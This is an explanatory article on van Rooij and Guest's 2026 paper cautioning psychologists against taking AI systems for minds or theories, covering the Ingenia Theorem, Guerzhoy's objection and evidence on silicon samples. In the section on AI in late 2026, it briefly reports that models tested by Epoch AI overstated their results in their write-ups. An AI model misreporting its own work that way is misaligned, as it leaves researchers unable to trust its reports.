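# Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, "Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence: What Could Possibly ..."

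## The paper, its three warnings and its reception

*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a short review article by Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, two computational cognitive scientists at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. They warn psychologists against three mistakes: taking AI systems for minds, taking them for theories of the mind, and believing that AI can automate cognitive science. The article went online on 16 June 2026 in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* (volume 35, issue 3, pages 193 to 200), a journal of the Association for Psychological Science. It belongs to a special issue on human and machine intelligence that Robert Goldstone, a psychologist at Indiana University, put together. An earlier version had been online as a preprint since 2025.

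Computational cognitive scientists describe mental abilities as computations and ask what those computations would have to be like. Their approach rests on computationalism, the view that cognition is a form of computation, or at least can be understood as one. Van Rooij and Guest argue from within this view, so they do not make the familiar objection that a brain is nothing like a computer. They also campaign against the uncritical adoption of AI in universities. In a passage written with colleagues, which Guest quotes on olivia.science's *Critical AI* page, they attribute the goal of human-like AI to circular reasoning and anthropomorphism. In a companion preprint from October 2025, *Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Psychologists*, Guest and van Rooij criticise a longer list of habits, including handing programming, writing and theorising over to AI products.

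### Participants and silicon samples

In an ordinary psychology experiment, researchers recruit participants, give them a task or a question, and look for patterns in what they do. A study of moral judgment might ask a few hundred people to read that a man whipped his pony for escaping, and to rate how wrong this was. The researchers can then change a detail of the story, or recruit a different group, and see whether the ratings differ.

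A large language model is the kind of program that runs ChatGPT. Developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to follow instructions. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, compare it to a die with billions of sides. Each word that could follow the text so far appears on some of the sides, and likelier words appear on more of them. The program rolls the die, adds the resulting word to the text, and repeats this until it rolls a marker for the end.

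A silicon sample is a set of answers from a language model that researchers use in place of answers from human participants. The prompt, as Schröder and colleagues describe it, specifies whom the model should imitate (American women over 40, say) and includes the story and the questionnaire. Running it a few hundred times produces what looks like a data file from a few hundred people. The method is fast and cheap, and it avoids some privacy problems. Companies already sell AI participants for market research, as Lin (2025) notes in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, a methodological guide for researchers who want to try the method.

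### Why psychology, and why now

Van Rooij and Guest think psychology is unusually likely to fall for such offers, for reasons older than language models. One is the replication crisis of the 2010s, when psychologists repeated many peer-reviewed experiments and failed to get the original results. Most of the field treated this as a problem of statistics and procedure. A typical reform was preregistration, where researchers commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before they collect data.

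Van Rooij and Guest think that was the wrong lesson. In their view, psychology's deeper problem is weak theory, and stricter rules for testing don't supply better theories. They blame hyperempiricism, the view that only empirical observation is useful for understanding cognition. In everyday research, it takes the form of what they call effects hunting, which means collecting more and more experimental effects without explaining the ability that produces them. One such effect is that bad deeds seem less unethical to people who keep encountering them. They argue that psychologists who already think of science as a procedure will find it easy to believe that a machine can carry it out. Silicon samples also let psychologists keep hunting effects, now with artificial participants too.

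Van Rooij and Guest find a different fault in AI, which has a history of confusing the things its engineers build with theories of cognition, or with minds. AI and psychology were once close partners, and both belong to the six traditional disciplines of cognitive science, along with philosophy, linguistics, neuroscience and anthropology. Over the last three decades, they say, psychology came to dominate cognitive science while AI researchers drifted away and took most of the tools for building computational theories with them. Now that the two fields are meeting again, van Rooij and Guest want psychologists to take back those tools, but fear that they will adopt AI's products instead.

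In the preprint, van Rooij and Guest cite nothing for their claim that psychologists mostly lack theoretical, computational and statistical skills, and the works they cite on how to repair psychology's theories are largely their own. The claim could still be right, and if it is, it would explain why so many people make the mistakes the paper warns about. But the three warnings don't depend on it, since psychologists' training has no bearing on whether a language model is a mind.

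### The three traps

The authors collect their warnings in a small table of "traps", each with the damage it does and a way to avoid it.

Van Rooij and Guest think the mistake behind silicon samples is taking an AI system for a mind. They call such a system a decoy, meaning something that appears to be like a human mind but is not. They base this on the Ingenia Theorem, a 2024 result that they and four co-authors present as proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is infeasible. They cite the theorem here but don't explain it again. Their table lists the damage as "dehumanisation" and "shoddy science". They don't argue for the first charge here but cite two earlier papers, one of which Guest co-wrote. The second is easier to see, because if what answers the questionnaire is not the kind of thing the researcher wants to know about, the study is about something else. They say that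 to avoid the trap, a researcher has to realise that AI systems are decoys.

The next trap is to present a model as a theory of the mind, even while knowing that the model is not a mind. Such a model may predict what participants do, and its internal activity may even correlate with brain recordings. Van Rooij and Guest argue that neither makes it an explanation, just as tide tables don't explain the tides. They warn that the trap makes theories worse, lets pseudo-explanations pass for real ones, and leads researchers to reason badly about how models bear on theories and to claim too much. It also hides the people who prepare the input, interpret the output and adjust the system so that it works. As protection, they remind researchers that prediction is not explanation and that correlation with a brain does not imply cognition. They add that doing well on a laboratory task is not the same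 as having a cognitive capacity, a general human ability such as reasoning or communication, and that systems that manage small problems will not scale up to the real world.

The last trap is the belief that cognitive science can be automated. For this trap, the table lists theoretical dead ends, pseudoscience, researchers who lose their skills, and a growing supply of decoys. It also lists the other two traps, which are linked to this one. Van Rooij and Guest hold, based on earlier proofs, that no efficient procedure can generate theories of human-level abilities. If so, anything an efficient procedure generates will be a decoy, and somebody will take it for a mind or a theory. Van Rooij and Guest advise researchers to think deeply, work slowly, take computationalism seriously and reject makeism, the view that building a system with cognition is sufficient, or even necessary, for explaining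 cognition.

Below the table, van Rooij and Guest add that all three traps are in a sense category errors, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for treating a thing as a kind of thing it is not. They say one driver of most of them is the success-to-truth inference, the mistake of concluding that a model is true because its predictions or correlations are good.

The remedies offer little practical advice. For example, someone who has "realised" that a language model is a decoy still doesn't know whether to use one to pilot a questionnaire.

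### What changed between preprint and article

The preprint's text is undated. Its reference list includes work from 2025, and Schröder and colleagues cited the preprint that August, so van Rooij and Guest must have posted it between January and August 2025. They seem to have circulated at least two versions. The abstract on PsyArXiv recommends studying the "scope and limits" of computational models, but the abstract in the PhilArchive copy lacks that phrase. The comparison below uses the PhilArchive copy.

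| Subject | Preprint: van Rooij and Guest | Article: *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems as stand-ins for people | They "cannot possibly approximate" human cognition and behaviour "in any reliable way" | They "cannot realistically approximate" these "in any reliable domain-general way" |
| Someone who calls an AI system a theory of cognition | Is "overstating" what the system can do | Is "more likely than not overstating" it |
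| Feasible computational accounts of general human abilities | Will not come from machine learning or otherwise | There is "no good reason to believe" that they will |
| Psychologists | Mostly lack theoretical, computational and statistical skills | Mostly lack "advanced" skills of these kinds |
| Lookup tables that predict behaviour without explaining it | A neural network or a language model counts as a compressed one | The comparison with neural networks and language models is gone from the sentence |

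Van Rooij and Guest also added a glossary of ten terms, plus a box and a figure on intractability. A problem is intractable if it can be solved in principle, but the resources required grow too fast with its size for this to be feasible. They thank Goldstone and an anonymous reviewer for feedback, but don't say which changes came from whom.

The first row matters most. "Domain-general" means able to handle inputs from a wide variety of domains rather than one fixed kind of problem. The preprint's unqualified "cannot possibly" was hard to reconcile with one of its own footnotes, where van Rooij and Guest allow that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on well-circumscribed tasks. The published sentence fits the footnote but narrows the argument. A psychologist who wants simulated answers to one questionnaire from one population isn't asking for anything domain-general, so the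 argument no longer rules that project out in principle, and whether it works has to be tested against human data. Van Rooij and Guest still see no benefit in replacing the people psychologists want to study with decoys.

"More likely than not" is also a real concession. It replaces a judgment about every AI system offered as a theory with a claim about what is probable for most of them, so someone has to examine the particular system. The third change replaces a prediction with a claim about the burden of proof.

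Van Rooij and Guest still make other strong statements, including that the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI and that careful tests, or even common sense, will easily unmask the decoys. For the tests they cite a 2024 study of language comprehension, which used models that were already old when the article appeared. The claim about tests concerns what current systems get wrong, so unlike a proof, it needs recent evidence.

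### Reception

The publicity was blunter than the article. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a press release for publication day, Guest states that AI "can never meaningfully replicate human cognition". Van Rooij adds that companies won't "even be able to get close" to human-level cognition, whatever resources they use. The release omits the qualifiers "realistically" and "domain-general". EurekAlert, a distribution service for science news, sent the same text to journalists, so people who first read the argument there got roughly the preprint's version.

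*What Do Human and Machine Minds Have to Offer Each Other?*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the special issue, discusses van Rooij and Guest's paper in one paragraph at the end. It includes their view that neither field is on solid ground and that combining them makes things worse, but leaves out the three traps.

Most of the other contributors are more hopeful. In his abstract for the *Introduction to the Special Issue on Human and Machine Intelligence*, Goldstone lists uses of AI in psychology, including building computational models of mental processes and automating the generation of study materials and procedures. These uses are close to what van Rooij and Guest warn about. Pennycook, Costello and Rand, in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Better Understand Human Intelligence* (2026), argue that language models can be useful to psychology beyond their current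 uses, such as coding qualitative data. Judith Fan sees generative AI as a strong tool for studying how people come up with drawings, stories and music. Katherine Collins and colleagues imagine lasting intellectual partnerships between people and machines.

Some of these authors disagree with van Rooij and Guest less than it seems. Gonzalez and Malloy, in *Toward Complementary Intelligence*, want AI that extends human cognition, but they refuse to redefine intelligence to suit what machines can do. Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Abstraction and Analogy in Humans and Machines* (2026), holds that accuracy on a benchmark is not enough. According to the association, Mitchell wants researchers to try variations that a system has never seen and to find out why it succeeds or fails. Van Rooij and Guest could agree with that, but Mitchell treats the outcome as open, while they think a proof has already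 settled it for anything as general as human cognition.

Van Rooij and Guest cite Dedre Gentner and Kenneth Forbus for their account of how psychology took over cognitive science while AI withdrew. But the separation was never complete, since Volume 35, Issue 3 (2026) of *Current Directions in Psychological Science* also contains an article by Gentner and Forbus on a computer model of analogy, which its subtitle describes as a "multidecade interaction" between the fields.

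As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published reply to the article, which is less than six months old. Other papers have cited the preprint, and two from 2025 use it very differently. Schröder and colleagues cite it to support their own claim that language models cannot simulate human psychology in scenarios too far from their training data. That claim is narrower than anything van Rooij and Guest argue, and Schröder's group went on to test it. Lin cites the preprint as one of several works on fundamental questions and accepts the first warning almost word for word, agreeing that language models process text without genuine cognition. Lin then explains how to simulate participants with them anyway, as a supplement to human data and with checks against it.

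## The claim that human-like AI is computationally out of reach

Van Rooij and Guest's first warning, that AI systems are decoys, depends on a proof by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from data about people, and they give her every advantage they can think of. The data contain no errors and come from the true distribution of human behaviour. Dr. Ingenia may use any machine learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. They also assume that cognition is computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist. They ask whether Dr. Ingenia can find one in a feasible amount of time.

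Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is infeasible even for Dr. Ingenia, it must also be infeasible for real engineers, who work with scraped, messy text.

### The learning problem

They call Dr. Ingenia's task AI-by-Learning. A situation $s$ is a string of $n$ bits, so $n$ measures how complex situations can get. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains the ones that people might display in situation $s$. Dr. Ingenia can draw pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and has enough memory for a program of at most $K$ bits. The task is to find a program of that size for an algorithm $A$ that, with probability at least $\delta(n)$ over the luck of the draw, satisfies

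$$\Pr\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n).$$

The first term is how often the algorithm does something a person might do, in situations drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. The fraction is how often it would do so by picking behaviours at random, and $\epsilon(n)$ is the margin by which it has to do better. Both $\epsilon(n)$ and $\delta(n)$ can be tiny, as long as they don't shrink faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$.

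Suppose that $n$ is 100, that 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, and that both functions equal $1/n^2$. Random picking then succeeds 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia needs an algorithm that succeeds 1.01% of the time, and only has to find it in one attempt out of 10,000. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set this extremely low bar.

### From a fast learner to a contradiction

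The proof works by reduction. A fast method for AI-by-Learning, if one existed, would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues describe Perfect-vs-Chance as somewhat unnatural and unconnected to cognition.

In Perfect-vs-Chance, the input is a size limit $k$ and samples that each pair a string of $n$ bits with a one-bit answer. The problem is to decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either some efficient program of at most $k$ bits always gives the right answer, or no program of that size beats a coin flip by more than a negligible margin. The problem is intractable, even though the wide gap between the two cases makes it look easy. Van Rooij and colleagues take this result from Hirahara (2022), *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, which settled a long-standing question about how hard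 it is to learn efficient programs.

Now suppose that somebody has a fast learner for AI-by-Learning. They could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance like this:

1. Give the learner the samples, treating the strings as situations and the one-bit answers as behaviours, and set $K = k$.
2. Test the program it returns on fresh samples and count the right answers.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program. If the learner succeeds once in 10,000 runs, the chance that 50,000 runs all fail is below 1%.
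4. If the best program clearly beats a coin flip, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, the learner will eventually return one that beats chance. If none exists, no program within the size limit can do well on the fresh samples. The number of runs and tests grows only moderately with $n$, so the whole procedure is fast. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so the fast learner cannot exist, which is the Ingenia Theorem.

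Van Rooij and colleagues extend the result to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each also has to deal with an unbounded range of situations. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could quickly build and join the pieces, they would have a fast way of building the whole.

### How long is "intractable"?

Computer scientists usually count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

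So the theorem is conditional. It assumes that P and NP are different, and more precisely that even a computer that makes random choices and occasionally errs can't solve all NP problems quickly (NP ⊄ BPP). Most experts believe both claims, but no one has proved either. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, still treats the question as open and raises the possibility that an AI will settle it.

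Illustrations of intractability usually compare methods that take, say, $n^3$ and $2^n$ steps. With $n = 100$ and a computer running a billion steps a second, the first method needs a million steps and finishes in a thousandth of a second. The second needs about 1.27 × 10³⁰ steps, which would take some 40 trillion years.

But the theorem does not establish that rate. NP-hardness rules out polynomial growth (given the assumptions), but many growth rates lie between polynomial and $2^n$. One of them, $n^{\log_2 n}$, eventually outgrows every fixed power of $n$, yet at $n = 100$ it is about 19 trillion steps, or five and a half hours of computing. Van Rooij and Guest conclude that the sun will die out first, but that requires knowing both the growth rate and the relevant $n$, and the theorem gives neither. *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects more broadly that such arguments ignore constant factors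 and the option of adding resources.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, raises a more serious problem in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). Guerzhoy argues that the proof is about something other than human behaviour. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published the critique in 2026.

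In the story about Dr. Ingenia, $\mathcal{D}$ stands for the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction, the learner gets samples from whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. A learner that works on human behaviour might fail completely on those samples, and then the reduction would prove nothing. The proof works only if the learner has to succeed on every distribution that a computer can efficiently sample from, and Guerzhoy points out that the appendix to the 2024 paper does require this. But then AI-by-Learning is just the problem of learning any function from examples, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are infeasible to learn.

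This also undermines the reasoning from ideal conditions. Perfect data and a low bar make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than the real one, but the task also requires coping with every possible distribution, which makes it much harder and which no AI company needs to do.

Guerzhoy backs this up with a reductio. Every step of the proof still works if we replace "human-like AI" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. It would follow that no program can feasibly learn to recognise those pictures, yet a neural network did so in 2012. The proof would also imply that no program can learn to tell dark images from bright ones, which only takes averaging the pixels. These tasks are learnable despite an enormous $n$ (a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels already takes about 1.2 million bits) because photographs and their labels have a lot of structure.

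This depends on the difference between worst-case hardness and the hardness of a particular case. An NP-hard problem has no fast method that handles every instance (assuming P ≠ NP), but many of its instances may be easy. A standard example is satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. It is NP-hard when each condition involves three variables, but a computer can solve it quickly when each involves two. Nobody has shown in general that NP problems that are hard in the worst case are also hard on average. According to its abstract, a mildly stronger version of the result in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* would show this, but the paper doesn't prove that version. Computational Complexity describes current AI as delivering most of the benefits people expected from P = NP while codes stay unbreakable. That might happen if many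 useful problems are easier than the worst case.

To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would need a mathematical definition of the distribution that people produce, and nobody has one. They might instead argue that because people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, human behaviour must contain some unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy grants that it may. For example, no program could learn to predict the messages of someone who encrypts them with a secret random key, but nobody would count failing to predict them as a failure to be human-like. And where people write out their intermediate steps, the learning problem may become much easier.

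A repair would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. No learner beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, but people don't face all possible problems. Convolutional networks, for instance, do well on photographs because their design suits how images are structured. It's possible that no learner has a bias that suits human behaviour, or that nobody will ever find one that does, but nobody has proved either.

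Guerzhoy has since added a weaker argument, from evolution.

 

A physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that if producing them is intractable, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. Of the two, Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP. A third possibility is that evolution never had to solve the worst case. It also had a whole planet and billions of years, and it didn't learn from samples of human behaviour. So evolution shows that physical processes can produce minds, but not that engineers can do it quickly from data.

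### What is left of the theorem

As of early December 2026, van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. Van Rooij and Guest rely on the theorem without mentioning the objection, although Guerzhoy had posted it in November 2024.

Without a reply, the objection looks decisive against the claim that human-like AI is computationally out of reach. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn every distribution, but human behaviour is only one distribution. The claim's defenders can still say that a computational account of the mind doesn't guarantee a practical way to build a mind, and that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. Guerzhoy agrees with the second point.

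The stronger conclusions don't follow from the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that existing systems necessarily miss even the low bar in the formula, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. But if the situation is the text so far and the behaviour is the next word, language models pick words that a person might write far more often than random picks from a dictionary would. That is only one kind of behaviour, and a model may still differ from people in ways that matter to a psychologist. Whether it does is an empirical question that can't be settled by the theorem.

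### Can anyone automate cognitive science?

A similar proof supports the third warning. In *How hard is cognitive science?*, Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021), including van Rooij, use the tools of computational cognitive science to analyse the task of cognitive scientists themselves. That task is to observe a system's behaviour and infer cognitive processes that could plausibly produce it.

*Intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025), an essay about the proof, explains that the scientist again works under ideal conditions, with complete, error-free data and no doubts about which effects are real. The explanation has to fit within a length limit $K$, much like Dr. Ingenia's program. There are $2^K$ strings of $K$ bits, so trying them all is infeasible for any sizeable $K$, and the question is whether a general shortcut exists.

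Rich and colleagues consider several levels of explanation. For a machine that sorts lists, these could be what task it performs, which sorting method it uses, and how its parts carry out that method. *How hard is cognitive science?* reports that the inference problem at each level is intractable or even uncomputable, where uncomputable means that no algorithm solves it in general, however long it runs.

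The worst-case objection applies here as well. These results are about a general problem, while a psychologist wants to explain one kind of system, the human mind. Even an uncomputable problem can be solved in particular cases. For example, no program can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop, but for many programs the answer is obvious.

The proof also applies to any scientist whose thinking is a computation, which on van Rooij and Guest's own view includes human scientists. They accept this, and say that since nobody has an efficient, reliable procedure for finding theories, researchers can only propose theories, often badly wrong ones, and work out their limits. But a machine could do that too. The proof rules out a guaranteed general method, which people don't have either, so it is no reason to think that machines in particular would fail.

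The argument is useful against hyperempiricism, the idea that enough data will produce a theory by itself. This objection holds even if the particular problem of explaining human minds turns out to be manageable.

Van Rooij and Guest also argue that scientific inference is more than statistical inference. A statistical test might show that older people rate the whipping of a pony as more wrong than younger people do. Whether this supports a theory of moral judgment depends on what the theory predicts, what the questionnaire measures and whether rival theories predict the same thing. They are right that no statistical test can settle this, but it follows only that one can't automate science with statistics alone. AI systems now also write arguments, run experiments and check proofs.

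Van Rooij and Guest warn that automation can hide paths that science should have taken, as well as erode researchers' skills. They offer no measurements of deskilling, but the worry doesn't depend on either proof. If anything, it becomes more pressing as the machines improve, because researchers will have more reason to hand over their thinking.

### AI in late 2026

Mathematics is a good test of how much worst-case hardness matters in practice. Silicon Reckoner's *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* defends a parallel claim, that settling open mathematical questions is inherently difficult to automate. Searching for a proof of limited length is NP-hard in general. Yet in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic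 mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the software that checked every step, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, in an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The work was therefore not fully automated, but the general hardness of proof search didn't prevent Alpöge and Claude from finding a proof.

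Cognitive science has no such checker. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) attributes the difficulty of automating science to concepts rather than computing time. Its "easy" problems, such as predicting protein structures, may take a lot of engineering, but they have a clear goal to optimise. The hard problem is finding the new concepts that great discoveries require. This argument seems a better basis for the third warning than the proofs because it makes testable predictions.

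The evidence so far is mixed. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave two models a harder task, which was to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models' write-ups overstated these results. Van Rooij and Guest could fairly cite those write-ups as a reason for caution. But a success rate that doubles in seven months is hard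 to reconcile with the claim that research cannot be automated at all.

None of this refutes the Ingenia Theorem, because the theorem concerns how closely AI resembles people, not how well it performs. Its formula counts how often an algorithm does what a person might do in the same situation. A chess program that finds moves no human would consider scores badly, however many games it wins. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human-like or -level" AI as if the two went together, but even a sound version of the theorem would leave open whether machines can match or exceed people at reasoning or science. And a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis may still predict poorly how a few hundred ordinary people would judge the man who whipped his pony.

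## Replacing human participants with language models

Psychologists can directly compare language models' questionnaire answers with people's, whether or not the Ingenia Theorem holds. They have done so since 2023, and the results depend heavily on what they use the model for. Predicting an average answer is much easier than predicting a particular person's.

### How researchers make a silicon sample

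*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral reasoning about healthcare, is a recent example of the method. Each session with a model counts as one participant. The researchers give the model a scenario and a series of questions, and keep the earlier conversation in the prompt because a human participant would remember it too. They clear the history before the next session. They ran 10 sessions per condition on each of 19 configurations of 12 models. Many studies also put a description of a person at the top of the prompt. The last step is to compare the answers with data from people, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the simulation worked.

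Lisa Argyle and colleagues coined the name "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3 short life descriptions taken from real respondents to American surveys and compared its answers, including votes, with the respondents' own.

Van Rooij and Guest criticize Dillion, Tandon and colleagues' *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023). Dillion's group showed GPT-3.5 a handful of rated moral scenarios and then had it rate 464 others, which ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the average human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation stayed above 0.93 for men, women and different age groups. GPT-3.5 did miss some judgments, such as people's condemnation of coaches who root for the opposing team.

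The paper by Dillion and colleagues, which van Rooij and Guest use as the case for replacement, is cautious. Dillion and colleagues call their result an anecdote, expect models will probably never fully replace people, and want psychologists to let simulated data shift their beliefs only slightly. They also think one model can stand in for only a single participant, because its answers converge towards one typical opinion. Companies that sell synthetic participants make bolder claims and would have been a better target.

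### Is it a category error?

Van Rooij and Guest's first objection is that a researcher who mistakes an AI system for a human mind commits a category error. Gilbert Ryle's best-known example of this error is a visitor who tours the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks where the university is. The visitor thinks the university is another building, when it is the way these buildings are organized. Ryle thought people make the same mistake when they think of the mind as a ghostly thing inside the body.

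Van Rooij and Guest cite Ryle without explaining the argument, and his view doesn't obviously support theirs. Ryle thought that having a mind is largely a matter of what someone can do and tends to do, so to find out whether a machine has a mind, you would have to look at what it does.

Defenders can also deny that they take models for minds. Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026), which is critical of the practice, fairly describes their position, which is that a language model is a mathematical model of human behaviour, much as a climate model is a tool for predicting the climate. On this view, using a language model to predict behaviour is no more a category error than using a computer to forecast rain.

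Researchers can still make this error in their statistics. In data from Schröder and colleagues, people rated the man who whipped his pony at −1.96 on average, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4. GPT-4o-mini's average was −3.58, and its ratings barely varied between runs (the standard deviation was 0.21, against 2.04 between people). If a researcher ran it 500 times and treated the runs as 500 participants, the usual formula would give a 95% margin of error of about 0.02, but the estimate would be 1.6 points away from the human average. More runs would only make the estimate of GPT-4o-mini's own average more precise.

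Some psychologists avoid the problem by studying the model itself. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) use psychology experiments to learn how language models behave. They warn that a model's answers to personality or morality questionnaires depend heavily on the prompt, so researchers should treat the answers as facts about that model with that prompt.

### "Well-circumscribed tasks"

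Van Rooij and Guest's second objection is that silicon samples are unreliable because AI systems are decoys. It is their only objection supported by a proof, and the proof has the gap that Guerzhoy identified. Even without the gap, the proof would be of little use here.

Most silicon samples are used for the kind of "well-circumscribed tasks" that van Rooij and Guest exempt in their preprint's footnote. A study of moral judgment might use one kind of question, about a few dozen short scenarios, with answers on a nine-point scale. The Ingenia Theorem is about how the difficulty of learning grows as situations become more complex without limit, so it doesn't establish how hard this fixed task is. A sound version of the theorem would imply that a model must fail on some inputs, but not that the questionnaire contains any of them.

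Van Rooij and Guest could reply that nobody knows in advance whether a task is well-circumscribed in the relevant sense. The best evidence for this comes from Schröder's group.

### Changing a few words

Schröder and colleagues reworded 30 of Dillion's scenarios, keeping most of the words but changing the meaning. In one, a man lashes his pony with a blade of grass. In another, someone closes the elevator door on an elderly mosquito instead of an elderly neighbour. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios, and collected ratings of both from four models, running each query ten times.

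| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur, a version of Llama trained on psychology experiments | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

With the blade of grass, people's average rating rose from −1.96 to −1.10, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from −3.58 to −3.56. With the mosquito, people's average rose from −2.36 to +1.22, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from −3.47 to −3.28. The models did respond to meaning to some extent. When the traps in one scenario caught rats instead of stray cats, GPT-4o-mini's rating rose by more than two points, though people's rose by four.

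The near-perfect correlations for the original wording are also less impressive than they look. All 30 original scenarios describe clearly good or clearly bad deeds. Going by the published averages, a program that gave every good deed +3 and every bad deed −3 would correlate with people's ratings at 0.99 too. So a model could get that score just by telling good from bad. The rewordings produce odd, in-between cases where this isn't enough.

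The experiment has limits. The researchers made the rewordings strange on purpose, and psychologists rarely need to know people's views on things like shutting out mosquitoes. The researchers also didn't ask the models to imitate anyone in particular. After they corrected for multiple tests, the correlation between original and reworded ratings was not significantly higher for Llama and Centaur than for people, although in a separate analysis rewording affected people and models differently.

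But I think the result is still the most damaging one for substitution, because the task stayed the same in every obvious way.

The correlation fell from 0.99 to about 0.5 or 0.6, even though the question, the scale and nearly all the words were unchanged. A psychologist who had validated GPT-4o-mini on the original scenarios would have had no warning of this drop.

### Do newer models do better?

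GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and nobody seems to have rerun the experiment on the models of late 2026. The comprehension study that van Rooij and Guest cite has the same problem. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues (2024) asked seven models and 400 people simple questions about short texts. The models did about as well as chance and often changed their answers when the researchers repeated a question. Current models would presumably do much better.

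But a better score wouldn't necessarily make language models better stand-ins for people. People read unlikely words more slowly, and until about 2022, models that predicted the next word better also predicted reading times better. Nautilus reports that Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen found the reverse for more powerful models since then. One reason is that some sentences are hard because they strain a reader's limited working memory, and the models don't have that limit. Hagendorff and colleagues similarly report that earlier models often showed human-like reasoning biases, which had largely disappeared from the newest models by 2024.

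*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) also finds that people and models differ in how they choose what to learn. So van Rooij and Guest may be right that tests can still distinguish models from people, but increasingly because the models lack human weaknesses.

### Predicting the results of experiments

The strongest evidence for silicon samples comes from studies that use them to predict average effects rather than individual people's answers. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with 105,165 American participants. For example, one group in an experiment might read a message about vaccination and another group a different message. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate answers from both groups and took the difference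 between the averages as its prediction of the effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated with the real results at 0.85 and were as good as or better than those of human forecasters.

Ashokkumar and colleagues published the final version in *Nature* in 2026, with slightly different counts. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have memorised the results. The correlation was lower in a second collection of very large studies, but still comparable to that of expert forecasters.

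GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how large the effects would be. Steve Bickley, of the School of Economics and Finance at Queensland University of Technology, notes that its estimates were about twice the real size. The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who trusted such an estimate would recruit only about a quarter of the people required.

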